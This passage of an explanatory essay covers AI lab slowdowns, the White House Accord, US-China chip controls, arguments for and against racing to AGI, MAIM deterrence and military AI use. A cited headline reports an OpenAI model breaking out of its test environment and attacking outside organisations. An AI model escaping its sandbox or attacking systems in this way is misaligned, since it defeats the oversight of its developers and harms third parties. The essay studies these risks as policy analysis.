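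In September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He argued that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Amodei wanted democratic countries to agree on common limits next, and then to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favourably.

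On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to make it follow human intentions more reliably. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's decision shows that competition had not made it impossible for the company to slow down.

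The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the pause's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the pause, as does everyone else's work. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain parts, and it measures only the delay. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI to making it safe, which could matter more than the pause itself.

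Anthropic also announced an experiment. After training a model more capable than any before, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if the world is six more generations of models away from an AI that nobody can stop, the voluntary wait would gain 84 days in total and the legal one 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its rivals do, and complains that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait alone.

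Amodei's position resembles that of a player in a stag hunt. Investors do not seem to have minded his unilateral restraint. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

OpenAI's record that autumn was mixed. It paused training of its most advanced model and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Altman also put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Yet OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and by mid-November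 it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. They suggested measuring AI's abilities by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied four days later that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards training methods it does not capture. The two leading companies both say they want limits, but by early December they had not agreed on what to limit.

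### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

A company that is ahead has an interest in rules that keep every company where it is. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Karpf made a related objection. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He also doubts that the industry should police itself.

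The plan gives the critics some grounds for their objections. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Audits and resident evaluators also cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, and an agreement among competitors to slow down looks much like a cartel.

On the other hand, the proposed waiting period would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mainly restrict whichever company was ahead. Many of the people who signed the staff letter worked for companies that were behind. A proposal can also be right even if it serves the companies' interests. In Gan's model, the rule that lowers the danger most also maximises the labs' joint profit. The charge of self-interest is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the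 rules, but a much weaker reason to have no rules.

### The White House Accord

The one common agreement so far leaves enforcement to the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

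- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

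The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

If OpenAI had already had such controls working, employees could at least have taken their warnings to someone other than the executives who wanted to meet the release date. The accord may make the race safer, but it sets no limit on the speed of development and no level of danger at which a company must stop. It has no penalty for violations, and each company finds its own auditor. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu.

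According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a real slowdown would require the companies to agree on what to limit, which could be a model's abilities or the computing power used for research. Somebody would have to check that they complied, and the methods for checking are still at an early stage. The government would have to remove legal obstacles to coordination, possibly including antitrust law, and bind any company that refused to join. Leicht judged in September that Trump was not interested and that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

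The companies have therefore not abandoned restraint, but each step so far has been small, voluntary or conditional on what others do. The American government could change this by requiring audits of the companies under its authority, and no rival state prevents it from doing so. People cite rivalry between states mainly to argue against going further. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

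## Whether the United States and China are racing each other

In objecting to a general pause, Amodei assumes that China would use one to get ahead. Many American politicians assume the same, and their belief is the main link between the companies' race and Harari's claim about nations. If the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first, American caution might only change who wins. Otherwise, the United States could be giving up safety to beat a rival that has a different goal.

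### Moves and responses since 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it tightened the limits to stop buyers from getting around them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

The Chinese government responded to the American controls by speeding up the development of its own chip industry. It had wanted one for decades, and in 2014 it set out to lead the world by 2030. But Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that the controls had kicked the effort "into high gear". Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41%.

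China also retaliated directly. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its controls again, China's commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, ten days after the United States had extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The following month, China suspended the rare-earth controls and the United States suspended the blacklist extension.

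Meanwhile, the Trump administration was loosening some of the chip controls. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. That summer it let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip with reduced performance. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) contrasts this with the national AI plan the administration published at about the same time, which was subtitled "Winning the Race". Chinese officials did not welcome the H20 and summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged security flaw, which the company denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected that China would then push harder for self-sufficiency.

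In January 2026 the United States went further and agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists several conditions, including that exporters had to show that the computing power they sent would not exceed half of what American customers received.

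American policy then tightened again. On 31 May the Commerce Department reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign branches needed licences too, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to 2023. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan had told Congress in April that distillation campaigns were serious but could improve a model only so far, and that Chinese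 researchers were also making genuine innovations.

In October, a month after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The latest American move closes a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in Thai or Malaysian data centres, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold,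 which works out at roughly 760 H200 chips, compared with the hundreds of thousands that American data centres hold. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get one.

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule could have a large effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips.

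The two governments are clearly responding to each other over chips. American controls led China to build its own chips and Chinese companies to look for loopholes, and the United States then closed the ones it found. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. But the United States relaxed the controls in 2025 and again in early 2026.

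It is much harder to find a government decision about AI itself that followed from the other side's progress. Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI could not have been a response to DeepSeek's R1 model, because he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, saying that R1 proved Trump right. Sacks was using a Chinese success to defend a decision that Trump had already made.

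### The case that there is a race

American officials say openly that they are racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump dismissing calls for a slowdown in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a clip included in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

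Some Chinese companies have similar ambitions. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading developer, also want to build AGI. The Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In its newest five-year plan, published in March 2026, the government says it will "explore development paths" for general AI.

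These statements are evidence of intent, but companies' ambitions are not government policy. Wu was also speaking at his company's annual showcase for customers, and talk of superintelligence attracts investors in China as well as in the United States.

### The case that China is doing something else

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and do not aim to achieve AGI. On the Brookings podcast he called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they are convinced AI will transform the economy but are not fixated on building a machine that can do everything. The government's main AI strategy, AI Plus, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious national AGI project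 would require. Chan thinks China does have something like a Manhattan Project for chips.

The spending figures support this. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about 40 times Alibaba's yearly figure in 2026. Alibaba is only one company, and the Chinese state also invests directly, including through a $138 billion venture fund whose priorities include robotics. Even so, a government determined to reach AGI first would presumably not let its companies be outspent by this much.

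The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than the difference in spending would suggest. In April Chan estimated the gap at several months or more. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the podcast with Chan in June that it was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three. Alibaba claimed the same month that its new Qwen4-Max rivalled the American leaders. Chinese companies also compete with one another and can learn from published research, so a small gap does not show that the Chinese government is trying to win a race.

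It is also unclear whether China is winning the contest to put AI to use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares conflicting figures. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. A Microsoft estimate from November 2025 put the share of working-age people using AI at 15% in China and 26% in the United States. China has a much clearer lead in robots, with about two million in its factories in 2024 compared with fewer than 400,000 in American ones.

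The sceptics are a smaller and less independent group than the number of publications suggests. Transformer's article relies partly on Chan. Rendall and colleagues cite the research behind that article, and two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which concludes from much the same evidence that the two countries are not currently racing to AGI. Edelman agrees that "race" is too simple a word but thinks the idea of a race matters more in China, where he sees a political and economic drive to compete. He thinks politicians in the United States mostly use the idea to justify policies afterwards.

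China's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to its aims. Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and applications partly to shortages of chips and money. A government that wanted AGI but could not get the chips might behave much the same way, at least until its own chip industry caught up. Analysts could be making the opposite mistake to the missile gap, underestimating a rival by assuming that China does not want what it cannot yet build.

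Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list some conditions they would not expect in a real race to AGI. Governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries and leading companies, and developers let anyone download many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Much of this is still true in late 2026. Moonshot released its newest model for anyone to download in November, though Alibaba did not do the same with Qwen4-Max. The November rule and the ban on Chinese AI in American agencies bring the two countries somewhat closer to how countries handled nuclear weapons.

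### Whether talk of a race can create one

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. Lu covers much of the same history in an article for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman sought billions in public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence contract, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the AI Action Plan and cited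 it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes elsewhere that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". As with the missile gap, many of those warning of a race stood to gain from the response, though that does not make them wrong. The industry was also divided over export controls, with Nvidia lobbying against them and Amodei calling for tighter ones. Lu traces the controls largely to researchers and officials who believed AGI might be near, some of whom had no product to sell.

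A false belief that China is racing could nevertheless start a race. If American leaders think China is racing, they will speed up. Chinese leaders may then decide they must keep up, and their response will seem to prove the Americans right. Rendall and colleagues think China could feel compelled to race in this way. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

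That is a single anecdote, and the wider record gives only modest support. American companies and officials have talked about an AI race since 2017. Nine years later, the Chinese government's main AI strategy is still about applications, and the strongest evidence of a turn toward AGI is a cautious phrase in the five-year plan. So far, American actions have changed Chinese policy far more than American talk has. The chip controls produced a large and expensive Chinese response within a few years.

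### What nationalism adds to commercial rivalry

Governments are separating the American and Chinese AI industries. Without nationalism, American AI companies would still compete fiercely with one another, and trade would tie the two countries together more closely than their governments now want. Nvidia wants to sell to China. Airbnb runs its customer service largely on Alibaba's Qwen because the model is fast and cheap, and CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges.

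The H200 rule is a clear example of relative advantage taking priority. Besides deciding how much computing power would be dangerous in Chinese hands, the United States limited exporters to half of what American customers received. This kind of limit protects a lead but doesn't cap the total, because exports could double if sales at home doubled. The November rule, by contrast, sets a fixed amount.

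Nationalism also gives companies an argument against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful AI models. On a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opponents warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. The campaign shows that opponents expected an appeal to national rivalry to work, but it doesn't show that the appeal decided the outcome. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that American companies win their government's patronage by combining economic and security aims in this way.

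But nationalism can also slow AI down. Export controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, and the Chinese government's preference for domestic chips pushes them towards inferior hardware. At least for now, the chip dispute has held back the country that was already behind, whereas Harari's argument implies that rivalry will make everybody go faster. Chan expects the controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run, which could leave the United States with a stronger rival and less influence over it.

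### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually realise this, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He therefore wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity. Shortly afterwards he started an investment fund that puts most of its money into energy, chips and data centres.

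His argument rests on three premises:

1. The winner will dominate everyone else.
2. The rival will not stop.
3. Losing would be worse than the risks of racing.

The Trump administration's version of the race differs from Aschenbrenner's more than the shared language suggests. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, said it aimed to keep sensitive "super intelligence" technology from those who might threaten national security (BIS (2026)). The phrase referred to chips already on sale, so it doesn't show that officials have adopted Aschenbrenner's view of the future.

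Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether the winner of an AI race would dominate may depend on the size of its lead. A country whose AI is at level 30 on an imaginary scale might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a large lead is difficult because a follower can steal a model, distil it or sabotage the leader's data centres. Most experts put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means holding off the best-equipped states. The American accusations about distillation support this argument, because a country is unlikely to dominate with a lead that six companies can erase by copying its models.

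Supporters of racing answer that once AI improves itself, a country with a small lead could advance faster than any rival could copy its work. This is less speculative than it was in 2024, now that AI writes most of the code at leading companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that people would be most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid self-improvement, and that no country would dominate if they did.

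The administration's version avoids this dispute but gives a much weaker reason to take risks. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares an economic victory in AI to securing oil rather than to building nuclear weapons. A country that loses a market can try to win it back, so there is no final victory that would justify a desperate rush.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they deny that any country is in that position. China does not appear to be racing now, and what it does later will depend partly on what the United States does. The best reply from those who favor racing is Aschenbrenner's prediction that the Chinese Communist Party will wake up to the importance of AGI, because China's current policy is a poor guide to what its government would do after watching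 an American company build AGI. But the prediction is also a reason not to race, since a rapid American advance seems the most likely thing to wake the Party up.

**Losing would be worse than the risk.** Suppose that racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of human extinction by 5. Racing is then worthwhile only if extinction is less than four times as bad as Chinese domination. People who think a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will therefore want to race at these odds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly argue that the added risk is larger than supporters of racing admit. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Safer models would also not prevent every disaster, since a small group could use an obedient AI to seize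 power, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop the leading country.

Aschenbrenner replied that a country with "a healthy lead" could use some of it for safety at the critical moment. This agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States finished, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using its lead for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes use part of its lead this way, but no government has yet done so.

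Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument by adjusting the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are what a country gets in each case.

| Outcome for a country | Racers' view | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

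They point out that in the last column a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. But it doesn't lose by racing either, and it still does better by racing if its rival races. So these two corrections alone give no reason to hold back. The case against racing also depends on one country's restraint making the other's more likely, or on cooperation bringing benefits of its own, such as shared safety research.

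American restraint would have to influence China considerably to be worthwhile. Suppose China has a 20% chance of holding back if the United States races. With the payoffs in the last column, American restraint is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 47%. With the racers' own payoffs, the chance would have to rise above 80%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the comparison shows that the two sides disagree about China's likely response as well as about the dangers of AI.

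The record since 2022 offers only indirect evidence of how either government would respond if the other slowed its AI development. China answered some American restrictions within days, and both governments backed down together in November 2025, which suggests that each pays close attention to the other. But when the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip to China, Chinese officials treated the offer with suspicion. Selling chips to a rival also differs from slowing one's own AI development, and neither government has yet done that to see how the other would respond.

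## AI in weapons and nuclear decisions, and the danger of war

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the winning AI. At most one country can win, so an American government that provokes China into racing might be starting a contest that China wins.

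How much the loser would suffer depends largely on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. So does much of the danger of war.

### How a race could start a war

The first way a race could lead to war is by speeding up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, calls the extreme case a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. One side's automated defences might mistake a patrol for an attack and fire, and the other side's might fire back. The exchange could do serious harm before anyone intervened.

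The second route is uncertainty about who is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 how this can cause a war between governments that would both rather settle. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each. If both think the odds are even, each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so an even split is better for both. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6, and no split can give both of them that much. AI makes it more likely that both sides will be this optimistic, because nobody can count AI the way they can count missiles. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's networks, causing the victim to overestimate its own forces.

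The third route is fear of the future, which can lead to war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose the odds are even today, but country A expects country B's AI to cut A's chance of winning to 20%. War is worth 0.4 to A now but will be worth only 0.1 later, and B will then have no reason to offer A much more than 0.1. B can promise to offer more, but nobody can enforce that promise once B is stronger. A therefore has a reason to attack early.

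Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars for this reason before, but they doubt that AI would easily cause one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. The risk would be greater if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. In quite a few of the Intelligence Rising games, the trailing side attacked the leading one, although those players risked nothing by doing so. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

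If nuclear weapons raised the damage from war to 2 for each side, or twice the value of the territory, even a country certain of winning would expect to lose 1 by fighting. Optimism and fear of the future would then no longer be enough to make war attractive. But this holds only while each side can retaliate. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to destroy its missiles on the ground, or shoot them all down, has a reason to act before that happens and, in a crisis, to fire first.

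### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Fearon, writing in the same collection as Brundage, argues that AI is unlikely to give any country the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, without being able to rehearse the operation. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even at 99.9% per target, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived. These figures assume that the failures are independent. An attacker that disabled the whole command system with a single cyberattack would have much better odds.

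Fearon responds to the cyberattack scenario by arguing that states already keep nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks and could do so more rigorously. Any loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender can continue to make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air or moving submarines into large lakes where enemy submarines cannot follow.

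A perfect missile defence seems even less likely to him. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that cannot get a missile through can attack another way. American missile defences seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.

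If Fearon is right, losing an AI race would be much less disastrous than supporters of racing fear. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. Even an enormous lead in AI would not by itself decide the outcome of such a crisis.

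The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the opposing possibility that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems and outwit its forces. Rendall and colleagues add that people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons. But he objects that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits. He also argues that racing to acquire such powers would make no sense, because nobody could trust their own leaders with them.

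Fearon makes a strong case that no government could be confident of disarming another, but as he partly concedes, it is less reassuring about accidents and panic. Countermeasures take time, and a state may feel exposed until they are ready. Some are themselves dangerous. A missile that ignores all messages after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back, and someone else could get control of a bomb hidden in a foreign city. Fearon also thinks that fear of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous even if neither side had planned one. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fear can make states quick to fire.

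AI could also matter in smaller wars. The first country to improve its targeting with AI might be able to seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. Fearon gives the example of China trying to knock out American forces near Taiwan at the start of an attack. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire.

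### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project and secretly corrupt the AI's training. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every country would expect this response, none would make a serious bid for dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it afterwards.

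MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, because by then it may be too late. Everyone can also see a nuclear attack, whereas a government may not know how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence. A false alarm like the missile gap could therefore lead to an attack on a project that posed no danger.

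The threat also works only if the rival believes it. The first premise in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects it would be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon that their nuclear weapons would protect them, they would have much less reason to attack.

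They would also have to think that sabotage would work. Suppose an attack on American data centres would lower the chance of American domination by 20 percentage points and raise the chance of nuclear war by 10 points. The attack would then be worthwhile only if domination were more than half as bad as nuclear war. If the Americans could soon rebuild, so that the attack lowered the chance of domination by only 5 points, domination would have to be more than twice as bad as nuclear war.

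Critics disagree about whether MAIM is worth trying to fix. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, while David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, examined what would have to change for MAIM to deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. A frightened government might well attempt sabotage, as MAIM suggests, but using MAIM to keep the peace would require governments to threaten the kind of preventive attack that makes a race dangerous.

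### What armed forces are doing

World military spending rose in 2025 for the eleventh year in a row, to $2.9 trillion, the highest figure the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has recorded (SIPRI, 2026). The table lists the three largest spenders and their usable nuclear warheads.

| Country | Military spending, 2025 | Change after inflation | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
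| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | about 3,700 |
| China | $336 billion (estimate) | +7.4% | about 620 |
| Russia | $190 billion (estimate) | +5.9% | about 4,400 |

The American figure fell largely because the United States cut military aid to other countries. European spending rose by 14%, mostly in response to Russia's war in Ukraine, and Spain's rose by half. Governments are arming against one another, but these totals don't separate spending on AI from spending on tanks and salaries, so they cannot show a military AI race.

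The nuclear figures give more reason for concern. About 4,000 of the world's warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and 2,100 to 2,200 of these are on high alert, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos. By about 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States, though even with 1,000 warheads, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of either country's today. Some Americans are urging their government to deploy more warheads in response. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

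Two technical changes could make a crisis harder to manage. SIPRI warns that more missiles can now carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a country under attack may not know which kind is coming. More missiles also carry several warheads each, which makes them tempting targets because one incoming warhead could destroy many.

SIPRI finds that armed forces now routinely use AI-assisted targeting, swarms of drones and autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how the United States and Israel used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to follow hundreds of thousands of moving objects and to assign targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. That rate would leave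 a single reviewer very little time for each target, but a large staff could spend longer, and the count alone doesn't show how carefully anyone checked.

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US military told its staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. This comes close to the third sign of a runaway race, which is giving up safety because of a rival. But it is a statement of priorities, and so weaker evidence than a case of commanders dropping a particular test to keep up with China would be.

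Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the states in the main United Nations talks agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In September 2025, 42 of them said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, while others thought existing law was enough. The states still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon, since a broad definition might cover guided missiles that many of them already own. The United States denied that existing law requires "context-appropriate human control and judgment", the compromise wording the talks' chair had proposed.

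### Who decides on a nuclear launch

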